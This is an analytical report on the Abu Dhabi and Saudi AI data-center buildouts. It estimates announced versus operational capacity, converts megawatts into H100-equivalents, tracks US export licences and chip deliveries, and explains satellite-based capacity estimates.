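# Gulf AI campuses: how much computing power they will deliver, and whether it will train frontier models or run them

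## The campuses, what was promised, and how capacity is measured

The UAE–US AI Campus is a group of data centers under construction in Abu Dhabi, with an announced capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans to build about 6 GW by 2034. Both plans date from May 2025, when President Donald Trump toured the Gulf, and both rely on American chips that require US government approval to export.

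Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce called the 10-square-mile project the largest of its kind outside the United States and said nuclear, solar and gas power would supply it. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna constructs the buildings. A week after the unveiling, OpenAI announced the campus's first large tenant project in *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners, and OpenAI expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026.

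The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in the same month and owns it. Humain's planned capacity is a company-wide total spread over several sites. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reported that in September 2026 Humain still aimed for 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. According to official Saudi data, all data centers in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026.

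How much these projects matter to the AI industry depends on how many of the promised megawatts end up powering working chips, and on whether those chips train new models or run existing ones.

### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts pieces of text from a very large dataset, and after every batch the training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make its predictions slightly better. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, shape the model further. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at or near the best in the world at the time. It may use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working on the same weights. These chips have to exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links to one another.

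Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. One copy of a model fits on a small group of chips, and copies that serve different users don't need to be connected to each other, so an operator can spread inference over many sites.

Training and inference also attract different customers. In *The Landlord Question*, an analysis of the Saudi buildout for the think tank AGSI, Marks describes inference as price-sensitive work that moves easily between data centers and can run on older chips. Marks says demand for frontier training comes from a few labs that need a steady supply of current chips, and that the work ties them to a site for years.

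The same chips can train AI models and run them, so a campus's hardware list doesn't show which use is planned. NVIDIA (2025) said Humain's data centers would be used for "training and deploying" AI models. The Commerce Department described the Abu Dhabi campus more in terms of inference, saying American cloud companies would use it to offer low-delay services to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km. Low delay is important to someone waiting for an answer but makes little difference to a pretraining run that lasts months. OpenAI used the language of both training and inference in one announcement, referring to "frontier-scale compute capacity" and to reaching users within a 2,000-mile radius.

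Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from running a model. To improve a model's programming, for example, a developer gives it a large set of problems, and the model writes many attempts at each one. A grader, such as a set of software tests or another model, scores the attempts. The training program then changes the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

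Writing all those attempts is mechanically inference, since the chips do the same work as when they answer a paying user. Attempts at hard problems run long, so this part can take a large share of the computing. It still counts as training because the end result is a changed model. This makes "inference only" a weaker restriction than it sounds, because a campus with hardware suited only to inference could, in principle, do a good part of a frontier training run. It would receive fresh weights, generate attempts, and send the scored text back to wherever the updates happen.

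### Power and compute

Developers give the capacity of AI data centers in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run, but a megawatt figure can mean two things.

IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves: the AI chips, the servers around them, and the network and storage equipment. Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and the rest of the building. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, connects the two with a simple formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

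facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is usually a building's total energy use divided by that of its computers over some period. Epoch AI's peak version uses power capacity instead of energy use, and it tends to be a little higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Without better data, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

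At those values, a site with 200 MW of IT power needs 240 to 280 MW in total. If the 200 MW is instead the power for the whole facility, only 143 to 167 MW is left for the computers.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commerce Department specified whether the gigawatt refers to IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's page on the Abu Dhabi cluster, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, treats it all as IT power. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, puts the cluster's price at $30 billion. Epoch AI's cost model gives about $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power and typically $30 billion for a gigawatt of facility power, so the reported price fits facility power better. This is weak evidence, because the round figure may leave out some of the equipment or reflect a negotiated price. But it is a reason to treat Epoch AI's reading as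 an assumption that may overstate the cluster's IT power.

Power says little about computing unless one also knows the chips, and chips improve quickly. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022. Epoch AI defines it by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second:

H100e = (number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

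The divisor is the speed of one H100. The speed listed on Nvidia's data sheet assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Most work cannot use this shortcut, so Epoch AI uses half the listed speed.

Epoch AI based the H100e on 8-bit arithmetic because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. It thinks inference is more likely to use smaller formats such as 4-bit integers. Inference speed also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the H100e does not measure. The unit is therefore better for estimating a site's training capacity than how many users it could serve, and two sites with equal H100e could serve quite different numbers of users.

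### What the companies and governments promised

All capacities in this table are announced figures. The Humain rows are cumulative, and each of the smaller Emirati projects is part of the one above it.

| Promise | Announced | Due | Builder | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, 5 GW | 15 May 2025 | No date | G42 | Not disclosed for the campus as a whole | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
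| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 15 May 2025; named on 22 May | No confirmed date; Khazna's target in October 2025 was within three years | G42, through Khazna | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
| First part of Stargate UAE, 200 MW | 22 May 2025 | 2026 | G42, through Khazna | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
| Humain, 1.9 GW | May 2025; restated September 2026 | 2030 | Humain, with partners | Varies by contract | xAI, Amazon and others |
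| Humain, about 6 GW | May 2025, as 6.6 GW; restated September 2026 as more than 6 GW | 2034 | Humain, with partners | Open | Open |

G42 pays for the buildings at Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. This matters for export control because the American government has to be satisfied with both the owner and the user.

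Humain's arrangements vary. Marks describes the Saudi model as that of a landlord who provides the building and power, while the tenant brings the chips, models and customers. Humain has also bought chips itself, and its first order from Nvidia was for 18,000. Fortune (2025) reported two further agreements that November: a 500 MW data center for Elon Musk's xAI, and a plan with Amazon and Nvidia to install 150,000 chips in Riyadh.

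The first 200 MW, the smallest item, has the firmest dates. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42, said it would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By 11 September 2026 Reuters gave the deadline only as "this year".

Sources also disagree about the size of the first part, which OpenAI, G42 and Reuters have all put at 200 MW. Khaleej Times' *Gitex 2025* (2025) quotes a conference speaker who expected 300 MW in 2026. The Emirati embassy in Washington said on 5 June 2026, in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), that the first 500 MW of the campus would be online by the end of the year. Yet the embassy's standing page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which it has updated since July 2026, still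 gives 200 MW. The speaker's 300 MW might be facility power for 200 MW of computers, which would come to 280 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, but this would not explain the 500 MW. The embassy may have been counting other tenants' buildings on the campus, but it gave no breakdown.

Dates for the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE are less firm. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, told a Dubai conference in October 2025 that the company was "targeting full build-out of the entire cluster within the next three years", in five phases, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). A G42 spokesperson told Varghese, in *New update on Stargate UAE*, that neither the rest of the gigawatt nor the wider campus had a confirmed completion date. The two statements are consistent if three years was a target rather than a commitment.

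The other 4 GW of the campus has no date, and its location has been in doubt since September 2026. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would likely become a network of data centers across the UAE because of Iranian attacks on the country's infrastructure. The first phase would continue at its current site, with added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

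### How the totals get double-counted

The three Emirati figures total 5 GW, not 6.2 GW, because the 200 MW is part of the 1 GW Stargate UAE, which is itself part of the 5 GW campus. The announcements make it easy to count the same capacity twice. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) linked the 200 MW directly to the 5 GW campus and listed OpenAI and its partners as the companies behind the whole campus. If the campus does break up into scattered sites, each new site will bring another announcement, and its capacity will also be part of the original 5 GW.

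"First phase" is also ambiguous. The Commerce Department used "Phase 1" for the full gigawatt, while Mubadala's chief used "first phase" for 200 MW. Anyone who combines "the first phase is 1 GW" with "the first phase opens in 2026" will expect five times too much capacity that year.

The Saudi numbers are harder to interpret. Nvidia's agreement of May 2025 covered up to 500 MW over five years. Humain's joint venture with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also started with a target of 500 MW by 2030. A month later, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025), Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, gave the joint venture's targets as 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034. Amin had already given the Financial Times almost exactly the same numbers for Humain as a whole, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of the interview. Semafor again reported them as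 company-wide targets in August 2025.

The 1.9 GW for Humain, 1.9 GW for the AMD venture, 500 MW for Nvidia and 500 MW for xAI are probably all part of a single 1.9 GW target. If they were separate, they would total 4.8 GW by 2030. Even 1.9 GW would require a faster pace than Amin described at the time, which was 50 MW by the end of 2025 and another 50 MW every quarter. If sustained, that pace would deliver about 1.05 GW by the end of 2030.

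Individual Saudi sites have the same problem. In September 2026 Humain and the developer DataVolt started work on 100 MW at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), in the trade magazine MEED, describes this as the start of a 1.5 GW campus, while TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) describes it as part of a 360 MW data center. Both can be right if the 360 MW is a stage of the larger plan. Later that month, MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) covered a Humain project as large as the company's entire target for 2034. Either Humain now plans to put nearly all its capacity on one campus, or it has raised its target without announcing it. Until Humain publishes a list of sites, its company-wide total is the only Saudi figure that can safely be added to other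 totals.

The two countries have announced about 11 GW, counting overlapping announcements once. Only 2.1 GW of that has a stated deadline of 2030 or earlier: the 200 MW in Abu Dhabi and Humain's 1.9 GW.

### From megawatts to chips

On 23 May 2025, Gulf Today (2025) ran an early Reuters estimate of how many chips 200 MW could power. The Stargate UAE partners had said they would install Nvidia's GB300 systems, and the analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts (kW). At that rate, 200 MW would power about 1,400 servers, or about 100,000 chips at roughly 2 kW each.

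Epoch AI estimates the same 200 MW at 253,000 H100e, or 1,265 per megawatt. If both figures are right, each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, or 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. That is Nvidia's published speed without sparsity for a chip of this generation.

Exactly 100,000 chips at that speed come to 253,000 H100e, so Epoch AI probably started from the same round number. The close match shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

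Epoch AI's own general formula gives a slightly lower answer:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers, which Reuters left out of its calculation. With it, each chip needs about 2.2 kW, so 200 MW of IT power supports about 90,000 chips, or 228,000 H100e. If the 200 MW is instead facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would support about 64,000 chips, or 163,000 H100e. Whether the figure refers to IT or facility power therefore affects the estimate much more than any uncertainty about the chip.

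Humain's first order provides a check on power per chip from outside Abu Dhabi. The company planned to put its 18,000 GB300 chips in a 50 MW data center, which is 2.8 kW per chip. Nvidia also sells "superchips" that join two of these processors, but the count must refer to single processors, since twice as many would need about 80 MW. At 2.2 kW each, 18,000 chips use 40 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 brings the building's total to between 48 and 56 MW. Humain's 50 MW therefore looks like facility power, though it could also be IT power with spare capacity. A megawatt of Saudi capacity may not hold the same number of chips as a megawatt of Emirati capacity as Epoch AI counts it.

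Each chip is also drawing more power. Humain's October 2026 expansion mixes GB300-generation chips with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives 84 MW for about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kW per chip. Newer chips use more power but do much more computing with it, so chip counts are becoming less and less informative.

This is why Epoch AI's estimate for the full gigawatt, which it projects at 2.02 million H100e in early 2028, is more than five times its estimate for the first 200 MW. Subtracting the first 200 MW leaves 1.77 million for the rest, or about 2,210 per megawatt, 75 percent more than in the first two buildings. Nobody has announced which chips will go in the other 800 MW. In such cases, Epoch AI infers the likely chip model from what the owner should have bought by the date in question, allowing three months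 between sale and installation.

If the whole gigawatt used the same chips as the first 200 MW, it would hold 1.27 million H100e, so more than a third of the 2.02 million depends on an assumption about future hardware. Under that assumption, a delay raises the number of H100e a campus eventually holds, but it doesn't improve the campus's position relative to data centers elsewhere, which get the newer chips too.

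At the same two rates, 1,265 and 2,210 H100e per megawatt, the 5 GW announced in the UAE would support roughly 6.3 to 11 million H100e, and Humain's announced 1.9 GW would support 2.4 to 4.2 million. If Humain means facility power, its range falls to 1.7 to 3 million at a peak PUE of 1.4. Buildings that open in the 2030s would presumably provide more H100e per megawatt than the higher rate.

### From announced to operational

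Capacity passes through four stages. It is announced when a company or government publicly promises it, licensed when the US government approves the chips for export, delivered when the chips arrive, and operational when they are running. Companies tend to announce capacity in megawatts, while governments license it in chips, so comparing stages requires the conversion above.

Capacity can differ greatly from one stage to the next, as it does in the UAE. The 5 GW from May 2025 is announced capacity. Kamel reported that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. These would use about 78 MW of IT power and provide about 88,000 H100e of computing power. In December, Mubadala's chief said the whole country had a "couple of thousand" chips. In May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had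 arrived but did not say how many.

"Licensed" has since become a less exact term for the UAE. A new export status that Washington granted in July 2026 lets G42 buy advanced chips without individual licences, so there is no longer a licensed number of chips to convert into megawatts. According to Hancock, this permission expires in 2027 unless G42 changes its structure. The company has held preliminary talks with American firms about selling a majority stake, which could extend its access to chips. Saudi Arabia does not have this status.

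Delivered chips cannot be used until they are in a finished building with power, cooling and a network. On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE as under construction, with an operational capacity of zero, and expected the first 200 MW to start running in December.

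## Export licences and chip deliveries

By early December 2026 the US government had announced licences to export the equivalent of 70,000 GB300 chips to Gulf companies, half to G42 and half to Humain. The number of these chips delivered so far is not public. By then Microsoft had also disclosed smaller licences for its own data centers in the UAE. Since July 2026 the main buyers in the UAE have not needed licences.

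### The reported deal for 500,000 chips a year

A much larger number has circulated since Trump's visit in May 2025. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that Washington was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year to 2027. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and American companies with data centers in the country would get the rest. Two people gave Reuters the same split and said the arrangement might last until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). All of these sources were anonymous, and they said the terms could still change.

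Neither government has confirmed the figure of 500,000 chips. MEED noted that officials did not say how many chips the campus would get at its unveiling. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* says only that the two countries would jointly regulate access to the computing power and reserve it largely for American cloud companies. The figure therefore comes from news reports of a draft, though the reports from two news agencies agree.

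The draft also did not define an advanced chip, which a working group was to do later. Bloomberg's sources expected G42 to get between 1 and 1.5 million H100e over the life of the deal. At about 2.5 H100e per GB300, that is 400,000 to 600,000 chips, or four to six years of G42's share. G42's share for 2025 to 2027 would total only about 760,000 H100e, so the sources must have assumed either an extension or faster chips.

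One condition in the draft survived. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States, according to Reuters' sources. Later in 2025, after the UAE had committed to matching investment, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed the export of several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to the country, according to TechInformed. The UAE reaffirmed the commitment in July 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

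A dollar value gives only a rough minimum number of chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at $7.6 billion including the buildings, or about $76,000 for each of 100,000 chips. The chips alone cost less than that, so $3 billion should buy at least 39,000 of them. These licences may include the ones Microsoft disclosed separately, so adding the two could count some chips twice.

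### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft has published more detail than either government, but it gives its figures in A100 equivalents, which are easy to mistake for numbers of chips. The A100, from 2020, is the H100's predecessor. In November 2025 Microsoft said that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft planned to ship as GB300s.

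An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) described this second batch as more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, but the real number is far smaller. An A100 performs about 6.24 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second and a GB300 about 5 × 10¹⁵, so one GB300 equals about eight A100s. On that basis, the September licences cover about 7,500 chips, or 19,000 H100e, which would use about 17 MW of IT power. Microsoft did not explain its conversion, and if it also counted the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, the number of chips would be even lower.

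The Abu Dhabi Media Office gives a total of over 80,000 A100-class chips for Microsoft. This looks like the sum of the two figures above (81,900) rather than a further licence.

Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents already in the UAE come to about 6,800 H100e, which would be about 6,800 chips even if they were all H100s and H200s. That is hard to reconcile with the statement by Mubadala's chief, a month later, that the whole country had a "couple of thousand" chips. He may have meant only the newest generation, or only Emirati-held chips.

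In November 2025 Microsoft had not yet shipped the GB300s. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that they would ship "in a matter of months" and go into Microsoft's own data centers, according to The Standard. They would add to the UAE's computing power but not to Stargate UAE's.

### The November 2025 licences and the first shipment

Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) reported that Khazna had started construction while the US rules on which chips could be exported were still undefined.

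The first approval for G42 itself with a published chip limit came on 19 November. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, "both companies" (G42 and Humain) could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That could mean a shared limit, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports a limit of 35,000 each, citing an emailed statement from the department.

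Some of G42's share may have been for projects other than OpenAI's cluster. In a statement reposted by AI Spectrum India, G42 linked the approval to Stargate UAE and to its work with Microsoft and the chipmakers AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras.

The approvals depended on security and reporting requirements that BIS was still discussing with the two companies. In a memo for the Middle East Institute (2026), Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish these requirements and set a timetable from approval to delivery. Soliman was concerned that regulatory delays reduce what buyers get for their money, because advanced chips are the best available only briefly.

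Almost six months passed before the UAE announced a delivery. On 8 May 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba said that the "first batch of advanced chips" had reached the country and more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026). He did not say how many chips had arrived or who received them. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that the shipments included ordinary processors and AI chips, and the South China Morning Post identified the AI chips as Blackwell Ultra, the generation the GB300 belongs to. "First" means first under the new partnership, since Microsoft already had older chips in the country.

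### Licence-free buyers in the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring export licences for the most important buyers in the UAE. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no limit on quantity. It covers UAE government agencies, G42, G42's cloud company Core42, and these American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

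The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Stargate UAE appears to meet this test, because its likely chip owner (G42), its operators (OpenAI and Oracle) and its user (OpenAI) are all on it. Other companies need a licence or a place on the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days on any request to join it. State-owned companies don't qualify automatically. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has to apply for licences, but BIS says it intends to treat the applications favourably.

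The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The American companies' exemptions have no end date. If G42's exemption lapsed, Oracle or OpenAI could still import chips without a licence, as long as G42 was neither the recipient nor a user. Meeting that condition would probably mean changing who owns the chips at Stargate UAE.

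### Saudi Arabia

The July rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, where Humain's licence for 35,000 chips is still the only one whose size is public. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco was serving customers with AMD MI355X chips, but didn't give the number of chips. The venture plans to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and reach up to 1 GW in total by 2030.

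Humain plans to install more Nvidia chips than its licence allows. Its first order was for 18,000 GB300s, and the October 2026 expansion would add about 27,000 chips, for a total of about 45,000. According to EconoTimes, installation of the added chips would begin in the last quarter of 2026 with Blackwell Ultra, followed by Vera Rubin in 2027. Each Vera Rubin chip should count as more than one GB300, which would put Humain further over its limit.

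Other export licences may cover some of the chips in Humain's 84 MW plan. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW is for an unnamed American customer, who might hold a separate licence. Humain may also have obtained a second licence without announcing it. The plan with Amazon for 150,000 chips in Riyadh would certainly need further approval, since that is over four times the number approved in 2025.

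Money may be limiting Humain as much as export licences are. On 8 November 2026, almost a year after the approval, the company signed two loan agreements with a Saudi state fund, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). One provides up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW of IT power. At 2.2 kW each, that is about 11,000 chips, less than a third of the number Humain is allowed to buy. The other provides up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW, forty times as much power.

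### Licences and deliveries so far

In this table, one A100e is equivalent to one A100. The figures for licensed chips are upper limits, except in Microsoft's first row, because the company disclosed only the chips it had installed or shipped.

| Date | Recipient | Chips licensed | Chips delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft, UAE | At least 21,500 A100e | 21,500 A100e by November 2025 | Microsoft; The Standard |
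| September 2025 | Microsoft, UAE | 60,400 A100e, as GB300s | None by early November 2025; no later count | Microsoft; The Standard |
| Later in 2025 | Buyers in the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth; may overlap with the row above | No count | TechInformed |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | No count | Commerce Department; Pietsch |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | No count | Commerce Department; Pietsch |
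| 8 May 2026 | UAE, recipient not named | No new licence | "First batch", no count | UAE Embassy |
| 10 July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No licence needed, no stated limit | No count | Federal Register |
| September 2026 | Humain's venture with AMD | No count | MI355X chips running, no count | Evertiq |

The licences with published numbers cover about 203,000 H100e, with 177,000 for G42 and Humain combined and 26,000 for Microsoft. The only delivery in the table with a number is Microsoft's older stock of 6,800 H100e, equal to about 3 percent of the licensed total.

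### How far the licences go

The Middle East Institute estimates 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which implies 2 kW per chip. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use 70 MW, about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW and 1.4 percent of the announced 5 GW. Humain's chips, the same number, would use just under 4 percent of its 1.9 GW target for 2030. Epoch AI's slightly higher figure for power per chip hardly changes these results.

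The first 200 MW needs 90,000 to 100,000 chips, so even if G42 sent all 35,000 there, it would be at least 55,000 short. Until July 2026, the missing chips could have come only under licences that nobody had publicly linked to the site, perhaps including one for Oracle. Since then, G42 and its American partners have been free to buy them. That leaves about five months to order, ship and install any still missing before December, when Epoch AI expects the site to open.

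Licensing in 2025 also fell far short of the reported draft, which allotted 100,000 chips to G42 and 400,000 to American companies for that year. G42 got approval for about a third of its share, and only in mid-November. Microsoft's September licences cover about 7,500 chips. Even if the licences worth several billion dollars covered tens of thousands more, the total would be well below 500,000.

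Under the draft, G42's own share is 100,000 chips a year. A gigawatt takes 450,000 to 500,000 GB300s, so filling Stargate UAE from that share alone would take four and a half to five years. Counting from 2025, G42 would have 300,000 chips by the end of 2027, enough for 600 to 660 MW. Epoch AI projects the full gigawatt for January 2028. Meeting that date would require chips that draw more power, or chips from someone else's share.

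At 3.1 kW per chip, as in Humain's October expansion, 100,000 chips a year would fill 310 MW annually, or a gigawatt in a little over three years. The annual gain would be smaller if Humain's 84 MW figure is facility power.

How much computing power G42 gets also depends on how Washington counts chips. The draft set a number of chips, so each new generation would have given G42 more computing power for the same quota. The November licences instead count GB300 equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as a GB300 uses twice as much of the allowance. Waiting for better hardware therefore wouldn't get G42 any more computing power, and since newer chips do more computing per watt, the same allowance would fill fewer megawatts.

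The American share would add much more capacity. Together, the two shares would supply 500,000 chips a year, or about a gigawatt of GB300s. Five years of deliveries at that rate would fill the whole 5 GW campus, so the reported quota roughly matches the announced project if the deal ran to around 2030. This makes the quota more believable, but the American companies wouldn't have had to put their chips on the campus, and Microsoft is putting its chips in its own buildings.

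The July rule has made the UAE's quota mostly irrelevant, and the expiry of G42's exemption in April 2027 now matters more. No chips have been announced yet for Stargate UAE's other 800 MW, and G42 would probably have to take delivery of most of them after that date.

### What licence data leave out

Licence records are normally confidential, so the public relies on governments and companies to announce licences for the Gulf, and some unannounced licences may exist. Microsoft disclosed its September 2025 licences only in November.

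An approved chip may also never ship. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to publish licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the records showed approvals for more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with entries labelled "Approved, not shipped". Some of the 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain could also be approved but not shipped.

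A delivery also does not show which building a chip is in. The chips that arrived in May 2026 may be in storage for Stargate UAE, which was still not running in mid-November, or in use at another Emirati data center. The plan to break up the campus adds to the uncertainty, because Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new layout (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Installed chips may also be out of service. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and Stan wrote in September that their services were still disrupted.

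Chips imported by American operators are the largest gap in counts based on licences. Before July 2026, these operators held their own licences, so a count of G42's approvals would miss them. Under the rule now in force, the eight approved companies can import any number of chips without leaving a licence record. BIS expects the rule as a whole to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year.

Neither the November approvals nor the July rule separates training from inference, so even a complete list of licences wouldn't show which the chips were for. American officials may eventually be able to find out. According to the UAE Embassy, G42 is testing a system that cryptographically tracks the workloads on its clusters and lets its American partners see in real time who is using the chips. The system is voluntary and is meant to detect unauthorized users.

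## Construction records and satellite images

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was running, though according to reports from November it was expected to open before the end of the year. In Saudi Arabia, Humain had started building 100 MW on the Red Sea coast and was looking for a contractor for another 100 MW in Riyadh. Most of the capacity announced in the two countries did not appear to be under construction yet.

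### Estimating capacity from above

When Epoch AI learns of a new data center, its researchers look for the building in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put up buildings. To count fans, the researchers need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

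The cooling units are useful because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The researchers then estimate the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

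The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

Permits are the other main source in the United States. Most data centers there need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and capacity of those generators. Developers often install enough to power the whole site, so the total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power, though a less reliable one at the largest AI data centers. Sometimes a company also discloses the number and type of chips it is installing, and Epoch AI can then calculate the site's power from the chips, a method it trusts more than the cooling model.

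The cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a cooling unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. They had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it may be less accurate on new sites. Epoch AI estimates more generally that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site listed at 200 MW, that range is 143 to 280 MW.

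Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. For a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, the researchers first applied their cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 GW for a single building. They noticed the mistake because the result was unrealistic for a building of that size. Using several sources makes such mistakes less likely. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates, from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW.

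The Abu Dhabi site has had far fewer checks. Epoch AI lists its cooling type as "unknown", so the cooling model can't be used. Epoch bases its timeline on satellite images, company disclosures and chip availability, and doesn't mention permits. The 200 MW is therefore almost certainly the companies' own figure rather than a measurement. The images can show whether the buildings are going up, but they don't yet provide an independent estimate of how much power the computers will have.

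### What the images show in Abu Dhabi

This is Epoch AI's full timeline for Stargate UAE, as updated on 23 November 2026:

| Date | Basis | State of the site | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | Observed | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 MW |
| 16 November 2025 | Observed | Buildings 1 and 2 partly built; no clear evidence of others | 0 MW |
| 1 December 2026 | Projected | Buildings 1 and 2 operational | 200 MW |
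| 1 January 2028 | Projected | Whole cluster operational | 1,000 MW |

The newest image listed is from 16 November 2025, which is more than a year ago and before the war with Iran began in February 2026. The December 2026 opening date is therefore an inference from how far the buildings had got a year earlier.

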